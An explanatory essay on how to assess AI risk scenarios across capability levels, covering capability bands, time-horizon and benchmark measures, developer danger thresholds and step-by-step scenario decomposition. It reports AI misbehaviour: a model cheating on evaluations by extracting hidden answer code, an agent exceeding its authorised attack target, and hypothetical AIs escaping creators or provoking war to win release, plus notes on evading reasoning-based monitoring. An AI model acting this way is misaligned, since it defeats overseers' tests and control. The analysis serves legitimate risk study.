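# AI risk scenarios at different capability levels, and how to analyse risk when the level is uncertain

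## Why every AI risk scenario depends on a capability assumption

An AI risk scenario describes a chain of events in which artificial intelligence leads to large-scale harm. Governments, companies and researchers write these scenarios to decide what to guard against, and the scenarios vary enormously. In one familiar example, a chatbot coaches a criminal group with little scientific training through making a biological weapon. In another, an AI system escapes from the company that built it, acquires money and computers, and overpowers every government on Earth.

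We can't estimate how likely either story is without assuming how capable the AI is. A chatbot that only repeats what the group could find in a textbook changes little, but one that can work out why their last attempt failed and what to try next may change a great deal. The escaped system has far more to do. It must get past security staff, earn or steal money, carry out plans over months while people hunt for it, and then win against opponents with armies. If it loses track of a task after an afternoon, it will fail early on. Two people can accept every step in that story and still disagree completely about the danger, because one is picturing a somewhat better chatbot and the other a system that outthinks whole institutions.

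Experts disagree widely about whether AI could escape human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, traces this to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. It also traces many of economists' disputes over AI's effect on wages and jobs to disagreement about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people can.

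### The basic terms

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a rough threshold for "large-scale" harm. It puts catastrophic risk at the level of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. It also models each risk as a pathway of steps leading to a harm, so that people can attach a precaution to a particular step. A full risk scenario includes such steps. A statement like "AI causes a pandemic" gives only the outcome, so an analyst has nothing to check.

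*Capability* means what an AI system can do when someone runs it and equips it well. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model solves harder problems when it has more computing power to work through an answer, or software tools such as a calculator.

A system's capability is distinct from what it tends to do and what its owners allow it to do. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a chatbot that refuses may still have the knowledge, and users can sometimes extract it by rephrasing the request or breaking it into small steps. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A scenario writer who treats refusal as inability can therefore underestimate the system's capability.

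A *capability assumption* is the level of AI capability that a scenario or forecast takes for granted, often without stating it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) responds to people who ask why AI risks can't wait until AI can do everything a human can. They assume that AI must match humans at everything before it can cause serious harm. The paper replies that AI able to hack computer systems or create bioweapons would threaten humanity even if it "couldn't iron a shirt". That seems right, so a low general level of capability doesn't guarantee safety.

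The remaining terms describe who causes the harm and how far it goes. *Misuse* is harm that people intend and that AI helps them cause. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. *Takeover* means that AI systems, or a few people using them, gain power that the rest of humanity cannot take back. These terms can overlap. If a general uses AI to make himself permanent dictator, that is both misuse and a takeover. A program that nobody can shut down, but that only runs on stolen servers, is a loss of control without a takeover.

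Capability alone does not produce any of these scenarios. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. A capable system that reliably does what its developers intend does not meet the propensity condition. A customer service chatbot that cannot rent computers or move money has far fewer opportunities than an agent that runs a company's cloud infrastructure. But only the capability assumption can rule scenarios out. If no system can carry out a step that a scenario requires, the scenario cannot happen, however badly the system behaves or however carelessly people deploy it.

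### Three bands of capability

A common scale of capability is useful, if only because it saves describing the AI again for every scenario. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios that policymakers can test their plans against. The five fall into three capability trajectories, which serve as convenient bands here. The names in the left-hand column are shorthand for the descriptions beside them.

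| Band | Standing relative to people | What the systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial systems | Outperform humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, though they may surpass experts in some domains | Write nearly all code and beat experts at cybersecurity; work like a competent assistant on well-defined tasks; remain weak at open-ended work, new insights and keeping skills they learn on the job |
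| Human-level systems | Match most humans at most cognitive tasks and outperform them in certain domains | Automate most of what a remote worker could do; finish projects that could take an experienced person a month or longer; typically need people for high-level direction |
| Superhuman systems | Outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Compress decades of scientific breakthroughs into years; learn from mistakes; coordinate with people and with other AI systems |

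The bands are a convenience, and an analyst should not rely on them too heavily. The Government Office for Science treated likelihood as outside the scope of the exercise and gives no probabilities for the bands, so there is no basis for treating the middle one as the expected outcome. The standard of comparison also changes from most humans to experts as the bands go up. A system that performs every profession's work about as well as an average member of the public would be a poor surgeon and a poor engineer. The human-level band covers the wide range between that system and one that beats the best surgeons and engineers.

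The superhuman band has a lower limit but no upper limit. The Government Office for Science describes systems that outperform experts "with significant advantages in certain domains", but a system that is slightly better than experts and one that is vastly better both fit the basic description. Because these would be very different opponents, a scenario that specifies only "superhuman AI" leaves its capability assumption incomplete.

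Real systems also have uneven abilities. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues describe models that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. A model can be in the partial band overall and still beat every human specialist at finding software flaws. For a cyberattack scenario, the model's level in that domain matters far more than its overall band.

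Two of the British scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, show how much outcomes can differ within the band. Both have the same capability score, the lowest of five. In Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with attackers, and misbehaving systems do limited damage. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best ones, attackers generally outpace defenders, and rogue systems occasionally gather resources and evade shutdown. The AI is much the same in both scenarios, but its distribution and the state of the defences differ.

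### Different catastrophes at different levels

The idea that AI poses different kinds of danger as it improves is older than today's chatbots. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2018, is among the earliest systematic statements of it. They credit the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with a coarser table in 2015, which sorted dangers by whether they arise before or after deployment and whether the cause lies inside or outside the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger replaced the two stages with increasing levels of AI power. Although they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, they list several dozen scenarios.

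Their scale of AI power has three main levels. Narrow AI may be superhuman in a single domain but lacks general intelligence and does not improve itself. Young AI is above most humans and below superintelligence; it has begun to improve itself and must fight for its own survival. Mature AI has already taken over the Earth and may later spread beyond it. The table's columns sort risks by whose agency causes the harm. They cover human error, human terror and humans who risk everyone's safety for profit; AI with bugs, the wrong goals or malevolent masters; conflict between several agents; and disasters without any agent, including those that happen because nobody built the AI that could have prevented them. The AI's power gives a rough idea of how long there is to prepare, and the location of agency shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

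Three cells show how the scheme works. The entry for narrow AI and human terror is AI in dangerous biotechnology, in which a biohacker uses a specialised program to work out the most dangerous genomes and starts several epidemics at once. The program has no aims of its own, so the catastrophe depends on the biohacker. One entry for young AI and wrong goals is an AI that stages a catastrophe to escape its creators, for instance by starting a nuclear war so that its operators will release it in the hope that it will help. The entry for mature AI and wrong goals is the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with an arbitrary goal, which controls the planet and uses human bodies as a source of atoms for paperclips.

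Turchin and Denkenberger claim that different types of catastrophe dominate at each capability level, and their best argument for this concerns young AI. A young AI lacks the time and resources to pursue its final goal. It has to avoid being switched off and stay ahead of rival AIs, so a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent AI would behave in almost the same way at this stage. Because it is only somewhat cleverer than people and in a hurry, it would probably choose crude means, such as provoking a nuclear war or making a simple bioweapon. A more capable AI that could build its own nanomachines could probably take over without killing anyone. If that is correct, greater capability removes some catastrophes and adds others, so analysts can't work out the risks of a stronger system by scaling up those of a weaker one.

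The remedies also depend on the assumed capability level. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably do little about narrow AI, because the danger of narrow AI comes from the people who use it. For example, alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match human intentions, does not stop a terrorist whose software already does what he wants.

This reasoning is about hypothetical systems, and Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probabilities to later work. Their table also contains an entry that fits poorly with the claim that different types of catastrophe dominate at different capability levels. In the narrow AI row, they list a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition with high probability. They suggest that the secret service of a nuclear superpower could, for example, gain this advantage by using narrow AI to exploit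 the weapons, information and money it already has. World takeover, which people usually associate with superintelligence, therefore also appears at the lowest capability level. "Dominate" can only mean that a type of catastrophe is typical of a level, and the exceptions may be serious.

A second difficulty is that the ladder mixes capability with circumstances and outcomes. Two of the steps within young AI are "jailed AI", which its creators still confine, and "hidden AI", which has escaped onto the internet. These may be equally capable, since the steps are distinguished by where the AI is. The mature stage begins with a "singleton", a single power that rules the world, which is an outcome rather than a capability. Bands that describe only what the AI can do make it easier to examine a capability assumption on its own, which is one reason to prefer them.

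Parts of the classification are out of date. It took its dates from a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which around 10 per cent of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023 and the 50 per cent mark fell in 2061. Human-level AI did not arrive in 2023, but by June 2026 the Government Office for Science was asking officials to plan for the possibility of AI that matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030, three decades before the survey's 50 per cent mark.

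The category of narrow AI is now more outdated than the dates. Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind driverless cars, military drones and computer viruses that write convincing phishing emails. Developers have since built general-purpose systems, in which a single model can write code, answer science questions and draft phishing emails. Such a system is too broad to count as narrow AI and too unreliable to count as young AI, but it fits in the partial band. Young AI corresponds roughly to the human-level band and the lower part of the superhuman band, and mature AI belongs at the far end of the superhuman band.

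### How far apart the possibilities lie

If experts agreed on how capable AI will be in a few years, a scenario's capability assumption would be a detail to look up. They do not agree. Bengio and colleagues consider everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration plausible by 2030, and find "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. They illustrate the range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body:

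- Progress stalls. AI does many tasks that would take a person hours, but it makes things up, loses coherence on longer work and needs substantial human support. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.
- Progress slows. AI is a useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own errors, and it still cannot learn new skills robustly.
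- Progress continues. AI is comparable to an expert collaborator and completes many professional tasks that might take a person a month, with humans setting the direction.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks, pursues broad strategic goals on its own and revises them when circumstances change. Here the parallel is DNA sequencing, where new methods made progress faster than exponential between 2000 and 2020.

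It is hard to tell whether AI progress will slow down or speed up. Shortages of data or energy could slow it, as could investors losing patience with the cost of ever larger training runs. AI could also speed up AI research, so that each advance brings the next one sooner, but there is very little evidence on how strong that feedback would be.

A stall or a slowdown leaves the world with partial systems. Continued progress leads to the edge of the human-level band or into it, and acceleration leads to human-level systems and perhaps past them. The range from the UK Government Office for Science is higher. Even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, so it includes no true plateau, and its top trajectory goes clearly beyond the human-level remote worker of the OECD's fastest scenario.

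The gap may partly reflect the few months between the two documents. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from 2025, report that the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 2.5 hours. The Government Office for Science gives 12 hours as of February 2026. One measure in one field cannot exclude a stall in 2027 or 2028. An analyst who adopts either range alone still leaves out possibilities that the other includes, so it is safer to combine the two, from a plateau to systems well beyond human experts.

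With a spread that wide, an analyst can still take the questions in a sensible order. The first is how to measure capability, because "human-level" means little without specifying the tasks and the people used for comparison. The second is the least an AI system must be able to do for each step of the scenario to succeed against the defences of its time. The analyst can then place the scenario in a capability band, or find that it fits none. Scenarios that look sound individually then need checking against each other, because it is easy to assume weak AI when counting the defences and strong AI when counting the threats. Finally, the analyst can weigh the risks across all the levels that remain possible and choose actions that would work at any of them.

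## Choosing a measure of capability

Analysts can choose from four main kinds of measure. Levels compare AI with human workers. Time horizons give the length of task a model can finish. Indexes merge many tests into one score, and developers' danger thresholds describe the harm a model could make possible. The same model can look like an assistant with uneven skills on one measure and a superhuman expert on another, so the choice of measure can determine what an analyst concludes about risk.

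### Levels of performance and generality

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do roughly what people can do. *Levels of AGI* splits the idea into performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

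| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system can be at one level in a narrow field and at another as a general system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a narrow Virtuoso. On the same scale, the general-purpose systems of about 2024 were only Emerging.

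Level 2 (Competent) is a stricter standard than the human-level band because it compares AI with skilled adults rather than with most humans. Most people speak no Portuguese, so a poor translation program could translate it better than most humans. To count as Competent, the program has to match the median translator who knows both languages.

A general rating also hides a system's greatest strengths. An AI that beats 99 per cent of specialists at 40 tasks out of 100, but does worse than the median specialist at the other 60, isn't rated Competent as a general system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

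The larger difficulty is that nobody has settled which tasks to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that tests should cover. It finds that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. For now, the levels are mostly a vocabulary that helps analysts state assumptions precisely, but they don't supply a measurement.

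### The length of task an AI can finish

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures capability by a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would. The figure also doesn't show how long the model can run unattended.

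METR's procedure has four steps:

1. Assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. The easiest include picking a shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. The longest take about 30 hours.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where too few people succeed, use an expert's estimate.
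3. Connect the model to tools and run it several times on each task.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

With some rearrangement, the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t / h is 1 and p is one half.

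*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, of about 55 minutes for its 50% horizon and about 20 minutes for its 80% horizon. Those two points imply a β of roughly 1.4. On that curve, the model has about a 5% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about two minutes. The two-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR has too few suitable tasks to measure such high reliability. The gap between the horizons also varies. Kwa and colleagues originally found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

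Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), notes that useful work may require success rates of 99 per cent or much higher. The rate that matters in a risk scenario depends on what happens after a failure. If a plan has five independent steps and any failure ends it, an AI with a 50 per cent chance of completing each step has a 3 per cent chance of completing the plan. At 80 per cent per step, the chance rises to 33 per cent. But an attacker who can retry a step unnoticed needs only one success, and five independent attempts at 50 per cent give a 97 per cent chance of at least one.

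In practice, repeated attempts at a task are far from independent, so retrying helps less than that sum suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to that length and always failed on another third. Retrying would have helped only with the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also find that, across 26 models, repeated runs on a task all ended the same way 83 per cent of the time, whereas a statistical model that treats runs as independent predicts about 60 per cent.

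The human completion times are also less precise than a figure in minutes implies. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, like new hires. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take the regular maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how capable it is at a given moment, which is usually what a risk scenario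 requires.

Equal multiples don't represent equal progress either. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

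### Where the test runs out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite behind these figures. The best models reached that range in the first half of 2026. Few of the tasks are long enough to distinguish between such models, so a handful of results can change the estimate greatly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates the trend to tasks that take a person a year, follows METR's rule and excludes every model above 16 hours from its fit.

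METR (2026) ran into the problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
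| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores and the general trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but whether an analyst should do the same depends on the scenario. The rule is right for assessing whether AI can do honest software work. But finding a hole in a test environment takes skill, and an AI would need a similar skill to escape its developers' control. An analyst studying that scenario would lose relevant evidence by marking the run as a failure.

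METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks where assessing success takes judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The best recent models were nonetheless "borderline above the bar" on that exercise, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Longer tasks therefore allow the suite to measure more capable models, but they don't make a măsure of software ability into a measure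 of judgement.

### One index from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that models often saturate leading benchmarks within two years. Scores are then close to the maximum and no longer distinguish between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI, partly avoids this problem by linking old benchmarks to new ones.

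The index works like a school examination board that has to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best explain all the known scores. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. The scale can still be used after an old benchmark saturates, as long as some models have been tested on both the old benchmark and a new one.

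The units of Epoch's index have no meaning outside it. Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150 by convention. Nguyen and Fithian note that, unlike METR, Epoch doesn't tie its scale to an outside quantity such as human time, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. No risk scenario states the capability a step requires in these units. The score also combines a model's results across fields, so two models with equal scores may have quite different strengths.

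These drawbacks matter less for questions about pace. METR used Anthropic's version of the index when it spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

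### Developers' danger thresholds

AI companies also set capability thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Of the four measures, these thresholds come closest to what a scenario writer wants to know, because they describe a model's contribution to harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The framework defines the levels separately for biological and chemical weapons and for AI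 that improves itself.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers giving people with basic technical training significant help in making known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers helping more capable groups make novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

Models have now reached or come near several thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in that field. METR judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), also from June, concludes that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but says that without safeguards it could significantly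 help well-resourced attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the predecessor of CB-1.

"Reached" can therefore mean that a company has shown that a model has a capability, or only that it could not rule it out. The company usually makes the judgement itself, and outsiders may disagree. Anthropic has another threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. METR's study found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed this threshold, though this is her interpretation and not a finding by Anthropic.

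It is difficult for anyone else to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Staff impressions are a poor substitute for that evidence. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The polls also asked about individual productivity, and one person's speed-up on a task is not the same as the company's overall speed-up.

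The thresholds also have wide gaps between them. A scenario may require an ability that falls between High and Critical, or one that no developer tracks, such as managing a front company for a year. Each developer writes its own definitions, so "High" at one doesn't correspond to a threshold at another.

### Uneven ability and the software around the model

A single number can mislead, partly because a model that improves in one field may not improve equally in others. The Government Office for Science, citing the policy researcher Helen Toner, calls AI progress "jagged". Training partly explains this unevenness. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, works well in mathematics and coding because a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to a task like choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm.

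An AI system's ability can vary widely within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, completed different kinds of research work on their own. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. It would be misleading to say either that these agents can do AI research or that they can't.

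The differences are larger across occupations. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time isn't a good guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt with questions about videos, where the time people needed was a weak predictor of whether the AI would succeed.

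In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from results inside companies that well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. He says the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents finish reliably grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's figures support part of this argument. In October its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on real work (the task length at which they succeed half the time) was a few hours at most, well short of the best scores on METR's suite.

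Some of that gap may come from how task times were measured. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a three-hour task there could take one of METR's outside contractors a day or more. The success rate on the real-world tasks was also rising quickly, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI's data are a good reason to discount benchmark horizons when a scenario involves messy work, but they don't show that progress has stalled.

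A model's score also depends on the software around it. A *harness*, or scaffold, is the program that gives a model its tools, feeds it information and controls what it can remember between steps. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

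The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher score is better evidence of capability, because it shows what the model can do with a better harness. An analyst of a misuse scenario should then ask whether the attacker could get that harness. The attacker probably could if the developer sells it with the model.

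### One model on several scales

Astra is also a good test of whether the measures agree, because many people have measured it. The right-hand column below gives an interpretation of how each result fits the three bands.

| Measure | Result for GPT-6 Astra | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold | Critical | Beyond most human experts in this domain |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | Human-level on these puzzles |
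| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | Below human level on the same puzzles |
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | 72.6%, at about 40 minutes a task | Partial, unless people fail as often |
| 50% time horizon without written reasoning | Probably 15 to 40 minutes | Partial |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 | Ahead of GPT-5 at 150; no band |

The computer-use result comes from OpenAI's launch material and the index score from Epoch AI. The horizon comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested how well the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. This figure is rough because Astra nearly saturated that suite too, and the testers consider anything from 8 minutes to an hour possible. It can't substitute for METR's usual horizon, because METR usually lets the model reason at length. METR's chart for its older suite ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's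 Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't include Astra.

The time horizon without written reasoning is only 15 to 40 minutes, but it matters for analysing deception scenarios. Developers often watch for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes as it works through a problem, so an AI that could plan only in writing would have trouble hiding a complicated scheme from them. Someone studying ordinary cyberattacks could ignore this figure.

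Astra's overall band remains uncertain. The evidence fits the partial band, which allows for exceptions such as surpassing experts at hacking. It doesn't rule out the human-level band, because none of these measures covers most cognitive tasks and compares the results with most humans. An analyst who saw only the cybersecurity threshold would probably rate Astra too high, and one who saw only the computer-use score would miss its most dangerous ability.

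### A short profile

For most scenarios, a capability profile of half a dozen lines works better than a single level, with one line for each domain the scenario relies on, such as software, biology, persuasion or long-term planning. Each line should give the best available result, the success rate behind it, the people the model was compared with, the harness and the date. If no test exists for a domain, its line should read "unknown", because analysts may otherwise fill it with the model's score from a better-measured domain. Sarma and colleagues likewise favour combining several imperfect signals over searching for one definitive metric.

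Four more entries describe how much work the system could do:

- Number of copies. A model that breaks into 5 per cent of the networks it attacks is a poor burglar on its own. If a thousand copies each attack a different network, they can expect about 50 successes. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.
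- Speed. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes for a computer task that took GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. That matters little to a group with a year to prepare, and a great deal in a contest with defenders who are repairing the same flaw.
- Cost. The median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. A thousand workloads of that size would cost $2.4 million a day, which a state could afford and a small criminal group could not.
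- Autonomy. Morris and colleagues grade this separately from performance, because a system may do expert work only while a person steers it. The profile should record how much human help each result involved.

A model's tendencies should be recorded separately from its capabilities. OpenAI reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is not a reason to lower the estimate of its hacking ability.

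A single scale is good enough for some jobs. METR's horizon or Epoch's index can show whether progress has sped up, since an error that affects every model equally barely changes the trend. The analyst should check that the measure stayed the same, because METR (2026) had to re-estimate its horizons when it changed its tasks and software in January. A single number is also enough when a scenario depends on one well-tested ability and the models are well below the test's ceiling. The three bands are adequate for a first sorting of scenarios, or for a meeting where officials need a shared picture of the future. When a scenario requires a model to hack, plan over months and manage people, the analyst needs the profile, and should expect the weakest relevant ability to matter more than the average.

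## Working out what a scenario requires of the AI

A capability profile shows what a system can do. To judge a scenario, an analyst also needs its required capability, meaning the least an AI system must be able to do for the scenario to work against the defences of its time. Authors seldom state this, but an analyst can usually derive it:

1. Write the scenario as a series of steps.
2. Name the ability that each step needs.
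3. Strike out abilities that people or ordinary tools can supply.
4. Set what remains against the defences of the time.
5. Add the conditions that aren't abilities: access, autonomy, number of copies, money and time.

### From a story to a list of abilities

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* begins each scenario with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, these are a model with dangerous knowledge, the release of a pathogen, and mass injury and death. Nearly all the difficulty lies between the hazard and the event, so an analyst has to fill in the steps that connect them.

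Engineers have two standard ways of doing this, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts both to AI. Event tree analysis starts with something going wrong and traces the possible consequences, while fault tree analysis starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Working backwards is often better for finding the minimum a scenario requires of the AI, because the analyst has to ask what else could have produced the same result.

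Take an invented scenario in which an extortion gang uses AI to black out a region for two weeks:

| Step | Ability needed | Who else could supply it | Left for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the office networks of several electricity companies | Breaking into business software | Criminals who sell access to networks they have already breached | Little |
| Reach the systems that control the grid | Understanding unfamiliar industrial equipment | A few specialists, none of whom the gang knows | Nearly everything |
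| Stay hidden for a month | Noticing the defenders' checks and adapting to them | A gang member, part of the time | Most of it |
| Cut the power everywhere at once | Timing | An ordinary scheduling program | Nothing |
| Stop engineers restoring power for two weeks | Predicting repairs and countering them | A few specialists | Nearly everything |

The AI in this scenario has to be very good with industrial control systems and fairly good at hiding. It can be poor at writing phishing emails, and it doesn't need any aims of its own.

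Some scenarios instead depend on the AI failing. If a hospital's AI prescribes the wrong doses to thousands of patients, its incompetence causes the harm. This scenario requires an AI capable enough that the hospital chooses to rely on it, but a better AI might make the scenario less likely.

### What people can supply

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates what attackers can do with little or no AI, then how much AI adds. Without that baseline, an analyst may attribute everything in the scenario to the AI. The baseline depends on the attacker. For example, the gang would need the AI to meet the requirement in the second row of the table, but a state that employs grid engineers would not.

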